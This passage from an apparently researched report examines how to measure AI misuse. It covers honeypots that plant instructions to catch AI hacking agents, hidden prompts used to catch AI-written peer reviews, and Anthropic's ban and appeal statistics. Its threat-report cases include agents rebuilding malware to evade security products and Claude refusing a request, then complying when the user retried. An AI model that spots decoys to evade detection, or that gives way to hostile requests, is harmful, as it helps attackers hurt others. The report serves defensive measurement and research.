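The result, published in January 2025, is decent evidence that somebody was already attacking servers with AI agents. The figure of one in a million divides agents by attempts, and a single script can make thousands of attempts, so it is not the share of attacks that AI carried out. If 10,000 attackers made the eight million attempts, eight agents would be 0.08% of attackers, and if 1,000 did, they would be 0.8%. The decoys used ten internet addresses and imitated one kind of remote-login service, so they could not detect attacks on better-defended targets. The test also did not cover human hackers who consult a chatbot. The catch rate is unknown because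 the researchers calibrated the test on agents they had built themselves from one model, GPT-4o.

That catch rate has probably fallen since. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, note that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, and that some attack agents recognise decoys. In one study they cite, an agent given clues correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots, compared with 19% without clues. A low count from an old-style honeypot in 2026 would therefore be a poor measure of how much AI hacking there is.

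The researchers' own traps don't rely on the agent obeying hidden instructions. A decoy requires something informative, such as a written record of changes, before it releases what the attacker wants, such as a set of passwords. The researchers then compare the wording with samples from known models. With 15 candidate models, this method identified the right one about 90% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The writing still helped identify the model when the researchers told agents to give a false model name.

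These are laboratory results, and an attacker whose model is not among the 15 would get a wrong label. Knowing which models attackers use would still help estimate prevalence, because a defender could apply each model's own catch rate instead of a single guess. It would not fix the narrow sampling frame.

### Consent, deception and harm to the innocent

A planted test deceives the people it measures, and how much that matters depends partly on what they have agreed to. ICML's reviewers had accepted the strict policy, though not this way of checking it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that breaking the policy on language models can lead to the rejection of every paper on which the reviewer is an author. NeurIPS reused the method in 2026 and met more open resistance. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer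 scientist Sören Auer wrote, "Designing a trap that presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship." Nihar Shah, who led the ICML test, told the same publication that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. A host could meet part of Auer's objection by stating in its rules that it sometimes plants tests, without describing them.

False flags are rare in a well-designed test, but the planted text can harm people in other ways. Auer converts the papers he reviews to another file format, which made some of the hidden instructions visible. He assumed that the authors had written them to win a favourable AI review and at first rejected the paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden instructions in a second paper. His mistake was understandable, because some authors do this. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports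 that Taylor & Francis retracted a paper containing phrases such as "immediately write a positive review", and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR 2026 treats hidden instructions as research misconduct. The NeurIPS committee told reviewers who wrote to it not to penalise the papers, but reviewers who noticed the text and did not write in were not told.

The penalties also affect people other than the offending reviewer. When ICML rejected a paper because of one author's reviewing, any co-authors lost it too. The organisers acknowledged that some area chairs would have to find new reviewers at short notice.

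Paid survey workers have less protection than academics. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 researchers said they had seen AI-written answers in their studies. Seven had reported or flagged a worker, seven had withheld payment and seven had confronted someone. The most common sign of AI use was writing style, which is much weaker evidence than a random phrase. Xu and Malkin avoided this harm by telling participants that they would record typing and mouse activity, and by paying everyone, including those they suspected of using AI. Researchers who only want to estimate how common AI use is can always do the same.

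### When the signal wears out

A planted test gets weaker as people learn about it. The ICML organisers said that theirs was easy to get around and probably caught only careless use, and some reviewers in Kim and colleagues' survey called it "already obsolete". The test also becomes less sensitive as models are trained to ignore instructions buried in documents, which makes them safer to use. If ICML ran the same test in 2027 and flagged half as many reviews, reviewers might be copying less, or models might be ignoring the instructions more often. To distinguish between these explanations, the organisers would need to measure the catch rate again with the models that reviewers were using at the time.

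Keeping hidden instructions secret helps them stay effective for longer but makes the results harder to check. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss its instructions in detail, saying this would make them less effective. A human reviewer might easily write the phrases that The Transmitter quotes, such as "The claims of the paper". One reviewer found the same instruction in all four of her papers. Outsiders can't tell whether NeurIPS used a few stock phrases throughout. If it did, it gave up the protection that ICML got from choosing at random among 170,000 phrases. A conference could keep the design private during reviewing, then publish the number of flags, the number of reviews checked, the catch rate and the odds of a false match.

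## Reading AI companies' misuse figures

A researcher can plant a test for peer reviewers or survey workers, but has no such access to people who use a chatbot to write scam messages or plan a break-in. A few may end up on a honeypot server. Otherwise the evidence is in the AI companies' own records, and the figures they publish from those records are mostly counts of what they caught, like the removal totals of Spotify and LinkedIn.

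### Why bans can rise while misuse falls

The number of accounts a company bans is roughly

bans = accounts × misuse rate × chance of detection,

where the misuse rate is the share of accounts that break the rules and the chance of detection is the share of those that the company finds and closes. Mistaken bans add to the total.

Suppose a company has 100 million accounts, 1% of them break its rules, and it catches one in ten of those. It bans 100,000 accounts. A year later it has 120 million accounts, the misuse rate has halved to 0.5%, and better software catches four in ten. It now bans 240,000 accounts, more than twice as many, even though the number breaking the rules has fallen from 1 million to 600,000. Bans can also fall while misuse rises, since a company that dismisses half its investigators will probably ban fewer accounts.

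An outsider who sees only the ban count knows one of the four quantities. Even if they also knew the number of accounts, they could not tell a change in misuse from a change in detection.

### Four half-years at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes account ban totals every six months on its Transparency Hub. In the July 23 update, Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. The hub's earliest total, published in February 2025, was 1.1 million (Anthropic, 2025).

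| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans fell by more than a third, then doubled, then rose nearly eightfold. Misuse may have followed the same path, but Anthropic's growth could explain much of the last jump. According to *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026), the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $17.0 billion in the third quarter. That leaves about $16.3 billion for the first half. Revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.4 billion, so if fourth-quarter revenue was at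 least as high, revenue grew at most about sixfold from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026.

If the number of accounts also grew sixfold, a one-third improvement in detection would explain the rest of the rise in bans, with no change in the misuse rate. If accounts only doubled, the misuse rate multiplied by the chance of detection must have roughly quadrupled. Revenue is a poor guide to the number of accounts, because a few large business customers can bring in more than millions of people on free plans. The hub doesn't include the total number of accounts or an estimate of how much misuse the company misses, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

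The stated grounds for bans also changed between reports. In August 2025, Anthropic named only its Usage Policy, the rules against harmful use. By January 2026, Anthropic (2026) had added its consumer terms, its commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which limits the countries where people may use Claude. The company may have banned people on these grounds all along and only later said so. If it did widen its enforcement, the 690,000 and the 1.45 million measure different things. An Anthropic help page confirms that the company may close an account opened from an unsupported location. A programmer banned for using Claude in an unsupported country to fix a website therefore counts the same as a banned fraudster. None of the four updates breaks down the bans by reason.

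Banned accounts can also outnumber the people behind them. Anthropic has described commercial services that resell access to Claude in countries where it does not offer the model. They spread the traffic over large networks of fraudulent accounts and open a new account whenever the company bans one. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. If Anthropic banned all of them every month and the operator replaced them each time, that operator alone would add 120,000 bans to a half-year total. The count can also miss misuse altogether. In one case from 2026, criminals stole a customer's API key, the code that lets a program use Claude and bills the customer for it, and continued attacking other organisations through the customer's account for about three weeks.

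The hub's child-safety figures are a little more informative, because Anthropic now says how it found the material. It reported 613 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house, in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports, a different unit, so the series is not quite continuous. The August 2025 page mentions only hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Later pages add a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued, and it produced 2,018 of the 2026 reports. Nearly all of those would have gone uncounted a year earlier. But hash matching still produced 12,614 reports, so the classifier explains only a small part of the rise. A breakdown of the 11.4 million bans by detection method would also help readers a great deal.

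### What successful appeals show about mistakes

The appeal figures have attracted more attention than the bans. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案*, an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), notes that only about one appeal in ten succeeded and concludes that Anthropic would rather punish ten thousand people wrongly than let one offender through. A defender of the company could argue the opposite from the same data, since Anthropic reversed only 0.37% of its bans.

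Neither figure is the error rate of all bans, because there were only 398,000 appeals against 11.4 million bans (3.5%), and the people who chose to appeal may not be representative. If every unappealed ban was correct, the error rate was 0.37%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, it was 10.6%, and Anthropic wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts. The true rate could also lie outside this range, because reviewers can reject a valid appeal or reinstate someone who broke the rules.

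People who know they are innocent and depend on their account have the most reason to appeal, and a reseller with 20,000 fake accounts has little. This suggests that unappealed bans were wrong less often than appealed ones. But a wrongly banned casual user of a free account may sign up again with another address instead of appealing. The appeals alone can't show which effect is larger.

The change over time is more worrying. The success rate of appeals tripled between the last two half-years, and so did overturned bans as a share of all bans, from 0.12% to 0.37%. Faster enforcement may have caught more innocent people. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, or more bans may have been based on a user's supposed location, which the user can disprove with a document.

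To measure the error rate, the company could draw 1,000 bans at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and have reviewers judge each again without knowing the first decision. If they found 50 mistakes, the error rate would be 5%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. For a company that handled 398,000 appeals in six months, another 1,000 reviews would add little work.

### What threat reports can show

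AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe specific operations that their investigators found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of harm, including hacking, scams, surveillance and distillation (here, using Claude's output to train a rival model). Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Anthropic (2025) similarly described its August 2025 report as a specialist team's investigations of sophisticated cases.

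Such reports are good evidence that a type of misuse has happened and of how it worked. In the September report, a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they no longer recognised it. A single consultant to Mali's security authorities used Claude to design a system for intercepting traffic on all the country's mobile networks. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. A government planning its defences can learn from one such case without knowing how common such cases are.

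The cases are poor evidence about proportions. Nearly every surveillance case involved a state-aligned operator, but a stalker who used Claude to profile a former partner would hardly count as notable or novel, so the report can't show what share of surveillance misuse comes from governments. The hacking cases all involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models, which carry extra safeguards. The safeguards may be working, fewer people may have used those models, or the investigators may have missed some cases. Comparing misuse between models would require knowing how much each model was used and searching both equally thoroughly.

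The report also contains limited evidence about the chance of detection. In one operation linked to Chinese security organs, Claude refused a request and then complied when the user tried again. In another, it complied over many sessions without any intervention. These cases show that detection sometimes fails, but they are too few to show how often.

Anthropic has also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of them and investigators found others. This group is more varied than a set of hand-picked examples, and it can support comparisons among the people Anthropic caught. But Anthropic issued 1.45 million bans in the second half of 2025 alone, so either most bans had nothing to do with hacking, or the 832 are only a selection of the hacking-related ones.

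OpenAI and Google publish similar reports, which occasionally include a ratio. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but gave no denominator. In the same report, it estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. That is reassuring, but both quantities are unknown, and the ratio would be the same whether scammers accounted for one conversation in a thousand or one in a million.

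In Google's January 2025 report on misuse of its Gemini model, Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of all use by the propaganda operations Google was already tracking. The total includes only operations that Google had identified, so a country whose operatives hide better would have a smaller share.

### Rule-breaking as a share of revenue

Anthropic has published one misuse figure with a clear denominator, in the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) it filed with the American securities regulator on October 26 for a planned public share sale. Securities law requires such filings to describe risks to the business. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic estimated in the filing that customers whose use broke its rules accounted for 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. On revenue of $33.2 billion,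 that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. An amended version of November 2 repeats the estimate.

According to EconoTimes's description of the amended filing, the estimate covers customers who violated either Anthropic's usage policies or its commercial terms, so it is not the share of Anthropic's business that comes from criminals. Customers who broke the commercial terms could include companies that resell access without permission or use Claude's output to build a competing model, and much of the work that passes through a reseller is probably ordinary programming. The filing does not name the customers, and the press accounts do not separate harmful use from breaches of contract. The estimate also seems to include everything these customers paid before Anthropic restricted or closed their accounts, including payments for legitimate work.

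In other respects the estimate is probably too low. It covers only customers whom Anthropic identified. The company expanded its detection in August and September and said the figure may change as monitoring improves. The estimate also barely reflects misuse of free accounts, because they bring in no revenue.

A share of revenue is also different from a share of customers. If 1% of customers break the rules and each spends six times the average, they account for 6% of revenue. Resellers buy in bulk, so the share of customers who break the rules could be far below 5%. It could also be above 5% if most offenders spend little.

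Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate the figure, because it warns investors that stricter enforcement could slow growth. It had some reason to choose a range wide enough to protect it from later complaints. According to the filing's cover, no regulator has judged its accuracy or adequacy, so the estimate is the company's own. It is still more useful than the ban count, because readers could compare it with a later share based on the same definition.

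### Sampling conversations instead of counting bans

A company can estimate its misuse rate by drawing conversations at random, having trained reviewers label each against a written rule, and reporting the share that breaks it. If 30 of 20,000 conversations break the rule, the estimated rate is 0.15%, with a margin of error from about 0.10% to 0.20%. This estimate doesn't depend on how many accounts the company banned that month or how good its automatic detection is.

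The main difficulty is measuring rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 concerns a serious attack, a sample of 20,000 will probably contain none. When a sample of n items contains no cases, the true rate is very likely below 3/n, which is 0.015% here, so the sample rules out little beyond common misuse.

A stratified sample does better. Suppose a company has a million conversations and its software flags 10,000 of them as suspicious. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and 9,000 of the rest.

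| | Conversations | Reviewed | Found to break the rule | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by software | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 990,000 | 9,000 | 1 | 110 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 201 | 2,110 |

The estimated misuse rate is 0.21%, with a range of about 0.18% to 0.27%. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would have contained about 21 cases and given a range of 0.12% to 0.30%. The table also gives the chance of detection, which no ban count includes. The software flagged about 2,000 of the 2,110 cases, or 95%. That estimate is shaky because it depends on a single case found among the unflagged conversations, and the true number of misses could be anywhere from about three to about 600. To narrow that range, the company would have to read many more unflagged conversations, which is the work a company short of reviewers is most likely to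 cut.

Reviewers can also misjudge what they read. One attacker in Anthropic's September report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards for reporting security flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. A reviewer who saw one of that person's conversations could easily have taken it for honest security testing. Criminals can also split a job into pieces that look harmless. A random sample will therefore understate deliberate misuse by skilled people, though it should work better for ordinary violations. If a model labels the conversations to protect users' privacy, the analyst has to correct for the model's errors, as with a detector.

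The choice of unit matters here as much as it did for music and social media. One conversation that produces working malware may do more harm than a thousand clumsy attempts at a phishing email, but a rate per conversation counts every conversation equally. The company could publish separate rates for each kind of misuse and for requests that the model refused. The sample also covers only conversations that the company stores. Some business customers pay for an arrangement under which it stores nothing, and people who run a downloaded model on their own computers have no host to keep a record.

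OpenAI has shown that an AI company can publish this kind of rate. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained such signs. These users were not misusing the service, but misuse poses the same measurement problem. OpenAI warned that small differences in method can change the result considerably when the behaviour is so rare.

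### What Meta and YouTube measure

Social media companies have published such rates for longer. Meta calls its measure prevalence. It takes a random sample of post views, has reviewers decide whether each post broke the rules, and reports the number of violating views per 10,000. For hate speech on Facebook, the estimate was 10 to 11 views per 10,000 in the third quarter of 2020 and 3 per 10,000 a year later. Facebook acted against about 22 million pieces of hate speech in each of those quarters, so these counts alone would not have shown that the chance of coming across hate speech had fallen by about 70%.

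YouTube's equivalent is the violative view rate, which it made public in April 2021. YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and calculates the share of views that went to videos breaking its rules. For the last quarter of 2020 the rate was 0.16% to 0.18%. YouTube says the rate can rise for a while after it tightens a rule, because videos that were previously allowed now count as violations.

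Both rates depend on the company's own rules, so a lenient host can have a low rate and still carry a lot of unpleasant material. Weighting by views is sensible when the harm comes from viewing, but it gives little weight to a post that only 50 people saw, even if those 50 were planning violence. For very rare categories, such as terrorism, Meta has sometimes published only an upper limit. The averages also hide differences between countries, and reviews may be less accurate in languages for which the company employs few reviewers.

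Meta has let outsiders check its work. In 2019, a group of academics it had asked to review its methods found them reasonable and recommended that it also publish how often its decisions were wrong. The accounting firm EY then examined the enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that Meta had stated them fairly and that its internal controls worked. The audit makes it less likely that Meta invented or miscalculated the numbers, but it is weaker evidence about the labels, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without agreeing with its definition of hate speech. An outside team with access to Meta's data could test the labels by drawing its own random sample of views and labelling it independently.

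Neither rate measures AI use, since a violating post counts the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. The method would be easy to adapt, though. A platform that already samples views for hate speech could have its reviewers, or a detector with known error rates, check each sampled post for undisclosed AI material.

### Victims and incident lists

Criminologists call crimes that never reach the official record the "dark figure", and they usually estimate it by surveying the public. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews a large random sample of people about crimes they have experienced, whether or not they reported them. It has found that victims report fewer than one fraud in seven to the authorities. If police records contained 500,000 frauds and victims reported one in seven, the true total would be about 3.5 million.

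Victim surveys don't rely on AI companies' data, and they include misuse of models that nobody hosts. But victims rarely know whether a scammer used AI. Researchers can instead combine the number of frauds from a survey with the AI share from a sample of scam messages. Barracuda, an email-security company, worked with academics to measure that share and estimated that AI wrote 51% of the spam it caught in April 2025, compared with 14% of emails that impersonated a manager or supplier to obtain money. These shares describe only messages that Barracuda's filters caught, and Barracuda benefits from a high figure because it sells protection from such emails. Multiplying the shares by a survey's total would also assume that AI-written messages succeed as often as others.

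Incident databases collect individual cases instead. Members of the public submit reports of harm, mostly news stories, to the AI Incident Database, where volunteers and editors sort them. The OECD runs a monitor that searches the news automatically. Both depend on what journalists cover, so they will include a deepfake of a head of state but probably miss a pensioner who lost a few hundred pounds to a cloned voice. If journalists lose interest in AI scams, the count will fall even if the scams continue.

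### Estimating a total from two lists

Two incomplete lists can help estimate how many cases are missing from both. Biologists use the same idea to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch are marked.

Suppose one organisation has a list of 200 cases of AI-assisted fraud in a particular year, another has 150, and 30 cases appear on both. The first organisation therefore found 30 of the second's 150 cases, or 20%. If it found 20% of all cases too, its 200 cases are a fifth of the total, which is

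200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000.

The two lists contain 320 different cases between them, so about 680 are on neither. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 700 to 1,260.

The calculation assumes that appearing on one list makes a case no more or less likely to appear on the other. Incident databases usually violate this assumption, because their compilers read the same newspapers. Suppose the second organisation had copied 15 of its cases from the first. Without them it would have 135 cases, 15 of them in common, and the estimate would be 200 × 135 / 15, or 1,800. Even when nobody copies, famous cases also make the estimate too low, because both organisations find them easily and the overlap grows.

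Other errors push the estimate up. If one list specialises in voice cloning and the other in fake investment sites, they will share few cases however complete they are. Two databases may also describe the same incident so differently that nobody matches the entries. If the real overlap were 40, the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 750. With a third list, the analyst can check whether cases on both of the first two appear on it more often than cases on only one. If they do, that suggests some cases are easier to find than others.

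Two AI companies could apply this method to their own lists of fraud operations to estimate how many both had missed. However, Anthropic says it shares intelligence about the operations it disrupts with industry partners where appropriate, so a discovery at one company can lead directly to a discovery at another. The companies would need to compare their lists as they stood before any exchange. Even then, the estimate would cover only operations that used both companies' models and that each company had some chance of catching. It would leave out, for example, a scammer who used one chatbot for an afternoon and never returned.

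## Getting access to the data

Most estimates so far come from outsiders using material they could collect without the host's help, such as public reviews, web pages and book previews. Some questions require data that outsiders can't collect. Only Amazon knows how many new titles come with an AI declaration, only LinkedIn knows how often people saw each post, and only AI companies can sample their users' conversations. The routes below are ordered roughly from those that need no help from the host to those that depend on it completely.

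| Route | What it can estimate | What is missing | Legal risk | How the host can shape the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public archives | AI share of public pages, papers and reviews, with controls from before 2022 | Views, private material | Low | Blocks the archive's crawler |
| Scraping | AI share of what is visible now | Views, a full list to sample from | Breach of contract, data protection law | Blocks scrapers, decides what a search returns |
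| Data donation | What volunteers saw, wrote or asked a chatbot | Everyone who refuses | Data protection law, the host's terms | Decides what an export contains, blocks collection tools |
| Paid or research interface | Trends across large samples | Whatever the host leaves out | Low for those who keep to the terms | Sets price, coverage and eligibility, or closes it |
| Access by law | Views, removals, internal flags | Smaller services, topics outside the law | Strict duties to protect the data | Objects on grounds of security or secrecy |
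| Staff inside the company | Potentially anything in its records | Whatever is outside the agreed scope | Confidentiality agreements | Sets the scope, redacts the findings |

### Public archives and scraping

Archives such as Common Crawl are the safest source, and their old snapshots are the only way to see many pages from before 2022. A website can stay out of Common Crawl by telling its crawler, the program that copies pages, not to visit. These opt-outs can change an estimate even if nobody writes differently. Suppose 25% of archived pages contain AI text. If the owners of a tenth of the pages, where the share is only 5%, then block the crawler, the share among the remaining pages rises to 27.2%. Researchers can check for this by recalculating the trend using only sites that appear in every snapshot.

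Some archives depend on the host's continued permission. In 2023 Reddit cut off Pushshift, an outside archive of its posts that many academics had used, and later restored access only for Reddit moderators.

A scraper is a program that visits a site and copies what it finds. It can collect newer and more specific material than an archive, but the host controls what the site shows. Amazon's search page, for example, shows rounded totals, which is one reason the growth in ebook releases remains in dispute. In the United States the main legal risk of scraping is probably a breach-of-contract claim. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably did not violate the main anti-hacking law. Later that year a trial court found that hiQ Labs, the company copying them, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

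Even an unsuccessful lawsuit can deter researchers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, in 2023 after it published research critical of the platform, based partly on scraped posts. A federal judge dismissed the case the following year, but a university department with no legal budget might have given up before then.

### Data that users hand over

In data donation, people give researchers a copy of their own records. European data protection law entitles them to the personal data a company holds about them, and many services let users export it. Donated records can include private chats with an AI model, which no archive or scraper can reach. They can also show what people saw, as did those from the browser extensions used for two of the LinkedIn estimates.

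The main weakness of data donation is that many people refuse. Only 55% of the survey workers who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to Sehgal and colleagues agreed to add their work records. If 1% of those who agreed had misused a chatbot, and those who refused were three times as likely to have done so, the share among everyone asked would be 1.9%. Researchers can't observe misuse among those who refuse, so they should report results under several assumptions about how common it is.

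Hosts can also obstruct data collection. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers whose browser extension let volunteers share the political adverts they saw, saying the project broke its rules against scraping. A donated chat may also contain other people's names and messages, which the donor has no right to give away, so researchers have to remove or protect them.

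### The closing of research interfaces

For years academics relied on free application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a program request data directly from a host. Twitter, now X, withdrew its free academic API in 2023, and the following year Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to follow public posts on Facebook and Instagram (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce whose policy research team includes Boutopoulou took evidence for a year and concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

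The replacements are narrower. X charges high fees for its API. Meta opened a Content Library to approved researchers, but they mostly have to analyse the posts inside a controlled computing environment, and researchers who can't take the posts out can't send them to a commercial AI-text detector. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) calls TikTok's research API "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". Other researchers buy data from brokers, as Wu and colleagues did for LinkedIn.

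Researchers can test an interface for gaps by checking whether it returns posts they collected another way. Suppose users donated 500 public posts and the interface returns 430 of them, so it is missing about 14%. If a detector flags 20% of the posts that are present and 50% of those that are missing, the overall flag rate is about 24%, but a study that relied on the interface alone would report 20%.

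### Article 40, step by step

The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms, creates a legal right to some access to data. Article 40 applies to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, which generally means they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Designations in August 2026 brought the number to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The list includes LinkedIn, TikTok, X, Facebook and Amazon's shop, but no scientific conferences or journals. Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Amazon is appealing after losing a court challenge to its designation.

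Article 40(12) covers data that is already public. Researchers, including those at non-profits, apply directly to the host. The European Commission (2025) lists four conditions: researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, and request only what they need to study "systemic risks". The Act uses that term for widespread harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections, public health and fundamental rights. The independence condition would probably exclude the detector companies that produced the best-known LinkedIn figures.

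Article 40(4) covers data that the host does not publish, such as views, removed posts and the scores its own software assigns. Applicants need "vetted researcher" status and apply through an EU portal. The Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator, decides in the country where the host has its European base. Researchers can also apply through the coordinator in their own country, but that coordinator can only give an opinion. Most decisions fall to Ireland's regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated by September 2025, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

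The Act sets seven conditions for vetted status. Applicants must

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who is paying for the work
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period they request are necessary and proportionate
- use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or what the host does to reduce them
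- commit to publishing the results free of charge.

Researchers outside the EU can apply, but they need a separate application for each platform, and the data must not be available by other means.

If the regulator approves, it sends the host a formal request. The host then has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it doesn't hold the data or because access would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator rules on the objection. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, the Irish regulator can also end access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

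Researchers can't easily request data they don't know exists, so hosts have to publish catalogues of what they hold. The detailed rules published on EUR-Lex don't require these catalogues to be complete, but they let applicants request unlisted data. Bruns's notes on a September 2026 talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, describe the catalogues so far as "highly superficial" (2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

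A study of AI prevalence suits this procedure because it needs little data. A random sample of 5,000 LinkedIn posts, without their authors' names, would give the share of flagged posts to within about 1.4 percentage points. With view counts, it would also give flagged posts' share of views, though less precisely, since a few posts get most of the views. Showing that undisclosed AI use is a systemic risk is harder. For deepfakes this should be fairly easy, because the Act lists marking realistic fake images, audio and video among the measures hosts can take. An applicant studying polished LinkedIn posts would have to argue that the posts mislead consumers or distort public debate.

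### Refusals and delays

Goanta and Iamnitchi were part of a team of three from two Dutch universities that applied on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Ireland's regulator refused on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days, which the rules allow. The application failed five of the seven conditions. The regulator did not accept that the applicants were researchers, partly because they had sent proof in a language that is not official in Ireland. It also wanted more information about their independence and security, why they needed the data and what they would publish. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame much of this on themselves. They advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving the university's lawyers and security staff from the start.

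By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). No researcher had obtained data by then, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). Weller said in mid-September that regulators had still not approved any application. Earlier that month, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes a request for data, so Weller is probably right.

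The delay matters less for studying past trends, provided the host still has the data, than for studying an ongoing fraud campaign. Because of the delay, nobody has tested the later stages either, in which a host can object to the request and has to deliver usable files.

### Enforcement and the case against X

So far, the Commission has enforced the simpler rules on public data. On October 24, 2025, it announced preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The case against Meta also covered its tools for reporting illegal content and challenging moderation decisions. Meta made binding commitments on those tools in December 2026, according to Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

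X received the first fine under the Act, €120 million, on December 5, 2025. One of the three breaches involved researchers' access to data. X's terms prohibited researchers from scraping public posts, and its application procedure created further obstacles, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. Elon Musk, X and a related company challenged the decision in three court cases in February 2026, according to heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*.

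X nevertheless produced a plan to comply, which the Commission accepted on July 16. X promised free access to public data, faster screening of applicants, and terms that no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping. It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), the board of national regulators called the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit itself. If X keeps its promises, academics could replace convenience samples of X posts with much better ones, although X would still decide who counts as eligible.

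### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot to come under Article 40 in its own right. The Act has no category for AI services, so the Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large search engine because its search function had 159.1 million users in the EU. The duties apply from January 2027. The Commission has not designated Claude, so researchers can't use Article 40 to request the figures missing from Anthropic's ban reports.

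Vermeulen and Lemoine note that search is only part of ChatGPT, and that it is unclear whether the designation covers ordinary chat. They argue that OpenAI may have to assess chat as a "related system". If the Commission disagrees, a researcher could request data about the sources ChatGPT cites but perhaps not about the scam messages people ask it to write.

The right to public data won't help much, since nearly all conversations are private. An applicant under Article 40(4) would have to show that misuse is a systemic risk, which is plausible for fraud or attacks on infrastructure. They would then have to justify access to highly sensitive records. Requesting a rate would be more realistic than requesting the conversations. If a team applied in mid-January 2027 and the Irish regulator took its full 80 working days, the decision would come in about May.

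### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a host usually have to break its rules, for example by asking a chatbot to help with fraud or by uploading undeclared AI material. The host can then close their accounts or sue them. A researcher who plans 200 uploads but loses the account after 20 can't estimate the catch rate precisely. If the host counts closed accounts, the test also adds one to its total.

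*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for good-faith research that follows accepted rules, such as reporting dangerous flaws before publishing them. AI companies would promise not to take legal action against this research. They would also protect researchers' accounts from suspension, either by letting an independent body such as a university vouch for testers or by offering an independent review of suspensions. Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but they can exclude their critics if they choose the testers themselves.

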